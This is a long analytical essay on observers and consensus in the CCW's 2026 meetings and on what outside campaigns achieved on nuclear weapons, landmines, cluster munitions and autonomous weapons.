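Russia complained mainly about the EU. On 13 November, the Russian representative accused the EU of continuing to "abuse its status as an observer" by politicising the discussion. NGOs lost access mostly because the rules put them in the same category as the EU. Russia also grouped them together at the preparatory committee, where it spoke of "non-governmental entities, including regional entities". Any limit Russia won against the EU under chapter 10 would also apply to the Red Cross and every campaign group.

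The EU could have coped with such a limit better than NGOs could. All its members are parties to the CCW, and Ireland could presumably have read out the EU's statement from its own seat, much as Venezuela spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement in 2022. The EU would have lost some standing, which its members evidently care about, but other delegations would still have heard its views. NGOs have no equivalent option, because a friendly government that borrows their arguments decides which ones to use.

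The restrictions would not have spared Russia much criticism either. Varella records that at the informal meeting in 2024, 46 states jointly expressed concern about Russia's conduct in Ukraine, and the EU condemned it again. Russia could not stop parties from making such statements, only keep them off the webcast, and doing so took up a day of the participants' time.

Russia gives a different account. At the preparatory committee it said that the chair of the annual conference on mines had offered a constructive solution, which EU countries in particular had not accepted. It also said it had no objection to observers taking part, especially on technical questions. Even so, Russia may have welcomed limits on NGOs as a side effect. Varella notes that Russia had previously tried to obstruct civil society in the CCW and other disarmament forums, and it vetoed many applicants to the UN cyber talks.

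### Are there good reasons to restrict observers?

Governments have to carry out a treaty and answer for breaking it. If a protocol bans a weapon, a defence ministry has to give it up and perhaps fight without it. A campaign that urged the ban bears none of that burden and doesn't answer to voters. It seems fair that the governments that take on the obligation should control the discussion.

This is a good argument for letting only states make decisions, which is already the rule. An observer cannot adopt or block a text, and a five-minute speech takes no authority away from the parties. There were also too few observers to crowd out governments at the November 2025 conference on mines. Its official report lists as observers the UN's mine action service, the EU, the Red Cross, a Geneva demining centre and just two NGOs (United Nations, 2025). The argument is weakest against the EU, Russia's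 actual target, because the treaty binds every EU member.

The need for privacy is a more serious reason to restrict observers. If a negotiator tries out a concession in public, the ministry at home may disown it the next day, so some bargaining has to happen in private. Atwood's advice that NGOs should help diplomats talk in private rests on the same idea. The need for privacy can justify closing a drafting session for an evening.

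But Russia's 2026 conditions would not have given governments any privacy. They changed who could comment and when, but observers would still have sat in the room all day and spoken at the end. It is also unclear whether privacy produces better compromises. In the closed meeting at the end of the review conference, the states that wanted a treaty gave up one wording after another, and Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate". Privacy may have made it easier for those states to retreat, but they got little in return.

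Observers can also be partisan or unrepresentative. Campaigns choose their causes and depend on donors, and most of those that attend meetings in Geneva are run from rich countries. The EU is not neutral on Ukraine. A government has an understandable grievance when a speaker that is not party to the treaty criticizes it.

It is hard to decide what counts as "politicised". The CCW is about what armies do with weapons, so a relevant statement will often be an accusation. In 2024, for example, the EU condemned Russia's use of anti-personnel mines, which one of the treaty's protocols covers. Under the terms Russia set for the preparatory committee, a demining group could have reported that it had found mines in a field but not who had laid them. If the group had said who laid them under the November terms, the government responsible could have ended the session for all observers.

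There are milder remedies for a biased speech. Thöni's committee limited general statements to five minutes and allowed each delegation up to three two-minute replies. A point of order, like Austria's, was also possible. If the NGOs present are unrepresentative, money for travel and earlier notice of meetings would do more than a shorter slot at the end of the day, which does nothing to bring in the missing ones.

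### How consensus turns an objection into leverage

In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker UN Office argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually gone "from an aspiration to a requirement". Issar writes that this leaves the system open to "strategic exploitation", because anyone who can withhold agreement gains leverage out of proportion to what is at stake.

The leverage is greatest at the procedural stage because states that can't agree on an agenda can't move on to any item, whereas states that can't agree on a treaty text can leave the law as it is and turn to the next item. Delegations that want an outcome are therefore under pressure to make concessions just to start talks.

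Russia could fairly reply that EU members were also withholding consent, since they refused its terms. Both sides preferred no agenda to the other's version. But the parties confirm the rules of procedure at each meeting, so a practice that dates back to 1995 needs every party's agreement each time. Austria and Ireland argued in 2024 that confirmation was meant to be a formality, not a chance to reopen the rules. If the existing rules and practice stayed in force until the parties agreed to change them, Russia would have needed everyone else's consent to restrict observers.

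Procedural delay also helps the objecting government. The meetings in 2023 and 2024 lasted three days each, so a day spent on procedure took up a third of the time, and delegations rushed through their statements on the remaining days. This hinders governments that want new rules on autonomous weapons but does almost no harm to those content with existing law, such as Russia. It told the 2024 meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no adapting.

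This has led to a suspicion that the dispute over observers was a pretext for delay. Russia made the same demands at the two protocol conferences, where no mandate on autonomous weapons was at stake, which suggests that it really did want to curb the EU. At the review conference, though, the dispute took time away from discussion of a proposal that Russia opposed. The lost time probably did not decide the result, since delegates had several days to discuss the proposal. It failed because Russia refused to negotiate, reportedly for lack of instructions from Moscow.

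Giving in would also have been risky, because Russia could have asked for the same terms, or stricter ones, the following year. Both sides seem to have understood this, since the 2024 report and Russia's statement to the preparatory committee each included a promise that the arrangement set no precedent. Even so, informal mode, which was unprecedented in 2023, had become the obvious solution by 2024.

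Many other forums avoid the problem by letting a majority settle procedural disputes. For instance, the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty decide together on an objection to an observer. Løvold notes that the CCW has no such remedy.

Like Russia, the United States has used an agenda in this way. In April 2026 the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states discuss disarmament but negotiate no treaties, suspended its opening meeting after the United States objected to having emerging technology on the agenda. The dispute was about the topic itself. *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States wanted the working group on emerging technology removed.

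In the CCW, by contrast, the United States spoke in support of observers in 2023, 2024 and 2026. It also opposed the mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which most of the NGOs present had come to seek. A government risks little by defending an NGO's right to speak if it can block whatever the NGO proposes.

### What goes missing when talks are informal or closed

When governments close a meeting, the public first loses the record of what was said. Anyone can check the exact wording of Russia's conditions of 13 November 2026 because the UN filmed and transcribed that meeting. The closed talks of November 2023 left no comparable record. Varella and Acheson could report the mandate that came out of those talks but not the debate over it, because governments had sent civil society out. That mandate shaped three years of work on autonomous weapons without committing anyone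 to a treaty. Readers of the report learned the mandate's wording but not which governments had insisted on it, so a member of parliament who wanted to question a minister about it had little information to use.

When observers can stay, their notes partly make up for a missing webcast. Varella's report on the 2024 meeting records that Palestine blamed the scale of civilian deaths in Gaza on AI-powered systems such as Lavender, which Israel's army has used to identify suspected militants. Israel replied that it used no AI system that chooses targets autonomously and that humans handled the identification. Both governments have a direct interest in these claims, so researchers and journalists should be able to look them up and test them.

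But Reaching Critical Will is a campaigning organisation. The same report describes Russia as having taken the conference "hostage", a description a Russian diplomat would not have used. With a recording, readers can check a partisan summary against what delegates said. Russia complained that observers politicise the meetings, but the dispute left the public more dependent on observers' accounts.

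Closed talks also leak, though unevenly. On the last night of the review conference, outsiders got the drafts fairly accurately but the reasons for objections only second-hand. Løvold reported the wording on the screen at about 2:00 and again by 3:30, but relied on "reportedly" and murmurs in the hallways to explain why Russia objected.

It is harder to show that a lack of outside expertise made any text worse. The best example comes from the same closed meeting, where a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on Friday afternoon. According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what this was, or how it would fit under a convention that is already a framework for protocols. A treaty lawyer from the Red Cross or a university might have cleared this up quickly, or warned that the term would cause trouble later. But delegates dropped it within hours anyway. Governments have their own lawyers,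 and an unsure delegate can step out and call someone. Observers had also been able to comment on the substance earlier, including at an online consultation that the expert group's chair held for them in January 2026, which Acheson (2026) describes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. But they could not react to wording that first appeared on the final afternoon.

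The damage to the CCW's older work is easier to see. Its conferences on mines and explosive remnants of war are meant to let governments compare what they are doing to reduce the harm. In 2024 France, Italy, Ukraine and the United States regretted that neither conference had been able to discuss substance. That same year, the Red Cross was warning that civilian casualties from landmines had risen dramatically. Both conferences failed again in 2026. Demining organisations had the most to contribute at these meetings, which were not about autonomous weapons.

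Some observers have given up on the CCW. On 14 November 2026, two days before the review conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside it, as governments had done for landmines in the 1990s. Its organisers could write their own rules on who attends and who speaks, but Russia and the United States would be free to stay away.

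## What did outside pressure achieve on nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions?

The landmine treaty that Herlofson wants governments to copy is the best-known case of outsiders changing a rule on weapons, but campaigners had already spent four decades working on nuclear arms when it was agreed. It is hard to say what they achieved, because protest tends to peak when a weapon frightens everyone, including the officials who later sign a treaty. A claim of influence is most credible when it specifies a decision, who made it and how an outsider's argument reached that person.

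### Scientists, fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan then signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London. Albert Einstein had signed it days before his death, and nine other scientists also signed. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and it called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to confer. Twenty-two people did so in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and an industrialist from the village paid for the meeting.

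Public protest made nuclear testing politically harder to continue. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. In St Louis, a citizens' group collected children's milk teeth and found that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that settles in bone, was building up in them. In *Resisting the Bomb*, the historian Lawrence Wittner (1997) uses government records to argue that these efforts worried leaders. President Eisenhower, for instance, told advisers in 1958 that world opinion did more than thermonuclear weapons to force certain policies on the United States. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a pause in testing that lasted nearly three years.

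Scientists could also reach governments privately. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1999) used Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to trace how ideas from Soviet scientists' meetings with Western colleagues entered Soviet policy. The main obstacle to a ban on all nuclear tests was detecting underground ones, which look much like small earthquakes on a seismograph. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference jointly proposed sealed, automatic recording stations so that fewer foreign inspectors would need to visit. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three of these "black boxes" and two or three inspections a year. Washington wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks on a full ban stalled.

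The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled a more successful intervention in 1962, when he passed on to a minister a colleague's suggestion to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. He heard back that Khrushchev was interested. Eisenhower had proposed much the same in 1959, but Sakharov may have helped make the American proposal acceptable in Moscow. Evangelista argues that the Soviet state gave outsiders very few ways to influence policy, but a leader who accepted an idea could act on it at once. A leader could also dismiss an idea at once, as Khrushchev did in 1961 when he answered Sakharov's objection to new tests by telling him to leave politics to the politicians.

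The American and Soviet governments would probably have reached a deal without outside pressure. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had scared both leaders. Both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and both wanted to make it harder for others, China above all, to build a bomb. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and each superpower carried out more tests after it than before.

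The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty dealt with the fallout that people had protested about but hardly slowed the arms race. Public pressure seems to have pushed leaders to address fallout, while their own military interests limited what they would agree to. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of the American test-ban group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and urged Kennedy to give his conciliatory speech of June 1963. That summer, letters to Congress were running about 15 to 1 against a ban, and Cousins helped organise the campaign for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

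### The Freeze and the arms control of the 1980s

In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and that November voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not, and President Reagan's arms build-up continued. The freeze never happened, so any effect the movement had must have been on something else.

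Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) compares several periods of American protest and finds that activists can push a reluctant administration into arms control talks. They may do this by threatening its electoral support, giving members of Congress a reason to trade weapons funding for arms control, or supplying ideas to officials who already favour negotiation. Reagan's officials had wanted to build up American weapons before negotiating. In May 1982, as the nuclear freeze movement spread, Reagan announced proposals for talks on strategic arms, which opened in June. Members of Congress later made their support for the MX, a new long-range missile, conditional on a more flexible American negotiating position.

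Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the White House had seen the Freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and a political threat in the 1984 election (*Toward Nuclear Abolition*, 2003). Reagan's language also changed. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and told protesters that he was with them.

But Reagan's first proposals required deep cuts in Soviet land-based missiles, which Moscow was unlikely to accept, and the Soviet delegation left the talks at the end of 1983. Protest had helped start the negotiations but could not make them succeed. The main agreement came in December 1987, after the Freeze movement had faded, when Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

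Supporters of Reagan credit American strength. NATO began deploying new missiles in Western Europe in November 1983 despite enormous demonstrations, and in their view this made the Soviet Union accept that it could not split the alliance. If the demonstrators had won, NATO would have had nothing to trade for the Soviet missiles. This is a serious objection, but protest did influence the terms of the trade. In 1981, partly to calm public opinion in Western Europe, Reagan had offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its own missiles. Some officials liked the offer because they expected the Soviets to refuse.

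Other accounts credit Gorbachev, who needed to cut military spending and thought the arms race was dangerous. Evangelista and Wittner reply that his views came partly from outsiders. In 1986 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged for American scientists from an environmental group to set up seismic monitors near the main Soviet test site, showing that a test ban could be checked. In February 1987 Sakharov told a forum in Moscow that missile cuts need not wait until the United States gave up its plans for missile defence. Gorbachev separated the two issues about two weeks later. However, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev was recommending the same step that month, so the timing is weak evidence that Sakharov influenced the decision.

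Knopf's narrower claim, that protest helped bring Reagan to the negotiating table, is better supported, both by votes in Congress and by the timing. Showing that protest ended the superpower arms race would take much more evidence.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that officials came to see nuclear use as wrong regardless of its military merits. She gives much of the credit to disarmament movements and non-nuclear governments, which insisted from the 1950s that nuclear weapons were unlike any others.

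Tannenwald's best evidence for a taboo on nuclear weapons comes from officials who disliked it. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that he felt constrained by it. Tannenwald finds that by the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders barely considered using nuclear weapons.

But evidence from the same war supports a more practical explanation for not using nuclear weapons. General Colin Powell had his staff study the nuclear options and learned that seriously damaging one Iraqi division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons. Leaders may also have held back out of prudence more than morality, because they feared setting a precedent that others would follow.

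Survey experiments cast doubt on the moral explanation, at least for the public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans how to destroy a terrorist nuclear laboratory. When nuclear and conventional strikes had the same chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to work, about 51% did. Many respondents avoided nuclear weapons only when a conventional strike was as likely to succeed.

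*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) asked respondents whether they would end an imagined war by invading, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% did when it would kill two million.

These results count less against Tannenwald's argument than they seem to, because a taboo could restrain a president and a few dozen officials without being widely shared, and people answering a survey aren't responsible for the consequences. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But the surveys do weaken the idea that campaigns work by making presidents fear the voters. If about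 half the public would accept a nuclear strike that saved American soldiers, that fear would not reliably stop a president from ordering one.

### How the landmine campaign left the consensus forums

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. The campaign first tried to strengthen the CCW's existing protocol on mines. Governments failed to agree at the 1995 review conference in Vienna, and in May 1996 they settled for modest new limits.

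That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports an audience of 50 states and 24 observers. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, with the ICBL present. The United States brought a package of demands, including an exception for Korea and a later starting date. The other delegations did not accept the package and adopted the treaty without the United States. In December, 122 countries signed it.

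Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, divides the campaigners' influence into two steps, the first of which was putting a ban on the agenda. They did this by teaching the public to associate landmines with maimed civilians and little military value. Governments had treated mines as ordinary equipment, and the United States had not considered them an arms control issue until campaigners and a few senators made them one.

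Once landmines were on the agenda, campaigners tried to change how governments saw their legality and use. They kept publicising the injuries, cultivated influential people and states, and attacked the arguments of governments opposed to a ban as incoherent. One ally, Senator Patrick Leahy, wrote to the French group Handicap International in January 1993, encouraging France to call for a review of the CCW's mines protocol. South Africa was an important convert because it had been the main African producer of mines and had used them extensively in neighbouring states.

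Rutherford lost his legs to a mine in Somalia and co-founded a survivors' group, so he knew the campaign well and had a stake in its reputation. Some of the campaign's figures were doubtful. The Nobel Committee gave the ICBL the 1997 Peace Prize and repeated an estimate of more than 100 million mines in the ground, but by 1998 newspapers were reporting that such totals were far too high.

An alternative explanation for the landmine ban is that governments gave up a weapon they could do without. The Cold War was over, few European armies expected an invasion, and a 1996 Red Cross study had questioned the military value of mines. That explains why so many governments were willing to join, and why defence ministries resisted less than they would have over tanks. It doesn't explain why governments acted in 1997, or why they chose a total ban when they already had a protocol with weaker limits.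 Axworthy and the campaigners supplied the deadline and the text.

### How the cluster munitions ban followed

A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like mines. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in 2006 gave campaigners fresh evidence of the harm. That November, CCW parties failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to meet in Oslo the following February, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

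The ban's supporters later used the consensus rule themselves to block a weaker alternative. In 2011 the United States and other large producers proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, urged on by campaigners, refused because they thought it would make the remaining types respectable again. This left the producers without a softer rule alongside the total ban, which they could not join on terms they liked.

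### Did the states outside the bans change their conduct?

The United States is the best example of an effect on countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty. It never joined, but Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that for decades it made no new antipersonnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than anyone else for clearance. It also transferred none until 2024. Some of this restraint predates the treaty, since Congress stopped exports in 1992, so the US record is evidence of the influence of the campaign and its Senate allies more than of the treaty itself.

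American restraint on landmines has largely ended. In late 2024 President Biden approved two transfers of mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the limits confining American use to Korea and ordered a new policy that would let commanders decide where to use mines, but only self-deactivating ones, which the Mine Ban Treaty also bans.

Other holdouts changed less. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's own survey, lists 12 countries that still make mines or reserve the right to, compared with more than 50 that once made them. It lists only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as apparently active producers. Russia has used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since the survey began in 1999. Myanmar has voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty since 2022, but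 this is little evidence of the army's position, because the diplomat casting the vote represented the government that the army had overthrown.

The treaty changed a great deal among its members. According to ICBL-CMC, 94 states have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013. They have since risen to 6,929 in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the treaty, accounted for about half of that total.

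The American record on cluster munitions was similar for a while. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them and complained that the political climate made export approvals difficult. The Biden administration then began sending large numbers to Ukraine in 2023. In 2026 the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans for further transfers to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States.

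Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the cluster munitions treaty, and both have used the weapon. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) counts 1,063 casualties worldwide in 2025, the second-highest total since the survey began. According to Mines Action Canada, at least 927 of these were in Ukraine.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its parliament voted 103 to 1 to withdraw, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*, and its membership ended in March 2025. The defence minister argued that such conventions matter only when all countries follow them, and Russia did not. Lithuania's exit did not lead many others to leave, and Vanuatu joined that September, which brought the treaty back to 112 parties.

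The Mine Ban Treaty lost more members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. Three states joined over the same period, and the treaty now has 162 parties. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and now plans to acquire a million more. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) criticises the plan as a threat to civilians.

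Ukraine could not leave the treaty because a party at war remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it declared the treaty "suspended" instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but expressed only "regret" at the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought "regret" was too weak. ICBL-CMC called member governments' public reaction relatively muted.

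Campaigners used the methods that had worked in the 1990s. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern and that a petition gathered at least 80,000 signatures. None of the five governments changed course. Their publics were thinking about Russian troops across the border, and photographs of distant victims were no longer enough to persuade them.

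The withdrawals come closest to testing the rival explanation, that governments joined because they had little need for mines. If that is right, those that feel a need should leave, and the five that left all lie next to or near Russia. Two of them, Finland and Poland, had joined late, in 2012. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, as have 161 others, many with enemies of their own. The norm still makes it harder to return to mines. The departing governments explained themselves at length, gave formal notice and waited six months, which they would not have bothered to do for an ordinary weapon. But they did not accept that the rule applied in the situation they most feared.

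### The humanitarian initiative and the nuclear ban

The Red Cross and Norway, which had experience with these campaigns' methods, helped apply them to nuclear weapons. Physicians in Australia had launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007. In 2010 the NPT's parties agreed on a sentence about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear war. Norway, Mexico and Austria then held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to a city and to the people trying to treat the wounded.

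This changed who could speak with authority. Nuclear powers have the secrets and expertise in talks on deterrence, but doctors and governments without nuclear weapons could contribute as much as anyone to a conference on burns, famine and hospital beds. Attendance grew from 127 states in Oslo to 158 in Vienna. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban. A forum that required consensus could not have started those talks, which produced the TPNW the following July.

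ICAN and its allied governments can fairly claim credit for the nuclear ban treaty's existence. Nuclear powers opposed it throughout, and no crisis or superpower bargain otherwise explains it. ICAN received the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. In a message that appears in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, wrote that the treaty had 101 signatories and parties by the end of 2026.

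The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons include South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan, which once had Soviet ones on its soil. None of the nine states that now have nuclear weapons has joined, nor has any member of NATO, nor have Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American protection. A few NATO members, including Germany and Norway, sent observers to the first two meetings of the parties. No NATO member sent observers to the third, in March 2025, as the war in Ukraine had made governments less willing even to observe.

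### Two review conferences in 2026

The NPT parties met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies a line stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons as a major cause. The United States insisted on keeping the line, but Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites had been removed. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward because there was no consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

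The TPNW's first review conference ran from 30 November to 4 December in New York. The parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they called nuclear deterrence a fallacy, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

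Outsiders had ample opportunity to take part in the conference. The UN registered 1,000 non-governmental participants, who held more than 80 side events, some on AI and nuclear weapons. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, addressed the conference for IPPNW (2026), the international physicians' federation from which ICAN grew.

The two meetings can't fairly be contrasted as failure and success, because agreement is much easier when the states that would have to disarm are absent. The NPT conference broke down because states that attack or threaten one another had to approve the same text. The last three NPT conference failures arose from disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, and they give little sign that the TPNW has damaged the NPT, as its opponents used to warn it would.

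### Has the ban moved any money?

ICAN never expected the nuclear powers to sign quickly. It argued that a ban treaty would stigmatise nuclear weapons, so that banks and pension funds would stop financing the companies that make them. This argument gained some support in January 2018, when ABP, the large Dutch civil servants' pension fund, decided to sell its shares in nuclear weapons producers. ABP cited the treaty among its reasons, although the Netherlands had voted against it.

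*Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a long-running research project by ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX, found 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in nuclear weapons producers in 2021 and 260 in early 2025. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not have caused the fall. Institutions can drop off the list because they sold a small holding for commercial reasons, and some, including Norway's state pension fund, had excluded nuclear weapons long before the treaty.

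The amounts invested are less encouraging for ICAN. The remaining investors' holdings grew in value as shares in arms companies rose after 2022. Some European financiers have also relaxed their policies. In 2025 the asset manager Allianz Global Investors moved to drop its exclusion of companies that supply the nuclear powers recognised by the NPT. Governments buy nuclear missiles, and they will pay what they have to. Nobody has shown that divestment delayed a weapon or made one noticeably more expensive.

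### What the successes had in common

The test ban, the mine ban and the cluster munitions ban all dealt with harm that had already happened and that outsiders could document. Campaigners against nuclear testing could point to radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and later campaigners could point to amputees and fields that nobody could plough. Their demands were also easy to state and to check, such as an end to bomb tests in the atmosphere. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) had the testimony of survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear testing, but it wanted to prevent a future war, and its opponents could answer that deterrence was preventing it.

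Each success needed somebody in power who wanted the result. Cousins could carry a letter to Khrushchev, but only governments could sign a test ban treaty. The ICBL had made a good case for a landmine ban for four years before Axworthy set a date for signing a treaty. The Freeze campaign had no such ally in the White House, which may be why it won arms talks and votes in Congress but not a freeze.

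The campaigns on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all got treaties by leaving the consensus forums, where a few governments would have blocked a text. Only the mine and cluster munition treaties brought in states that had to give up many of the weapons. By contrast, three nuclear powers negotiated the test ban among themselves with no outsiders present, and it bound the states that did nearly all the testing.

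The outcome seems to have depended most on how much military capability states had to give up. They could move nuclear tests underground, and most armies could fight without mines or cluster munitions. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine made giving up mines seem more dangerous to its neighbours, five of them left the landmine treaty, which had looked secure for a generation. The nuclear powers have always considered a ban too great a military sacrifice, and a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with 101 signatories and parties, has not changed that. Campaigners can gather evidence, find a sympathetic minister and choose a forum with better rules, but they have much less control over whether generals think they need the weapon.

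## How did campaigners bring autonomous weapons before governments, and how far have they got?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons got the subject onto a UN agenda faster than the landmine campaign got its treaty, even though they could only forecast harm, while landmine campaigners could point to injuries that surgeons had already treated. Thirteen years later, governments have a draft text and a large majority in favour of negotiating, but they have not agreed on a rule.

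### From a committee of academics to the UN

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began warning in the British press in 2007 that armies were moving towards robots that would decide whom to kill. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Besides a ban on armed autonomous machines, they initially wanted governments to discuss keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned craft and robot weapons out of space. Few governments took notice. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked the Secretary-General to convene a group on robotic weapons, but nothing came of the request.

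Campaigners made progress once a large NGO took up the subject. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. They argued, mostly on legal grounds, that a machine could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter or judge whether the likely civilian deaths were excessive for the military gain. They also argued that if a machine killed the wrong people, it would be hard to hold anybody responsible. Some experts at the time expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years.

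Two days later the US Defense Department issued a policy on autonomy in weapons that required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officials must have been drafting it long before the report came out, so campaigners can't claim credit for it.

Human Rights Watch and other NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots) in London in April 2013. That spring Christof Heyns, Alston's successor, asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, making and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until governments had agreed on rules. The major military powers ignored his request, but France, whose ambassador was chairing the CCW's annual meeting, offered the CCW as a forum. In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to hold four days of informal discussions, which took place in May 2014, 18 months after *Losing Humanity*.

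The choice of forum probably explains much of the speed. Governments that disliked a ban could safely agree to discuss it in the CCW, where they could later block anything they objected to. Campaigners accepted the forum partly because the CCW's parties had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army used them in battle, and the campaign wanted to repeat that, though few armies had wanted blinding lasers very much.

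### Why the large NGOs took it up

The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied why leading NGOs adopt some causes and pass over others that look just as serious. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), which draws on surveys, focus groups and interviews with people who work in such organisations, Carpenter argues that the merits of a cause only partly explain this choice. Smaller groups watch a few well-connected organisations, which on weapons are chiefly the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and follow when one of these "hubs" adopts a cause. A cause that the hubs decline seldom makes progress.

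Staff at the leading organisations ask whether a cause has victims, a culprit and a feasible remedy. According to Carpenter, they also ask who is proposing it and how it would fit with their existing campaigns and partners. Autonomous weapons did badly on nearly all of these questions. They had no victims and sounded like science fiction, and ICRAC's founders were academics from outside the group that had campaigned against mines. In a 2011 article, Carpenter treated autonomous weapons as a cause that the leading organisations had passed over.

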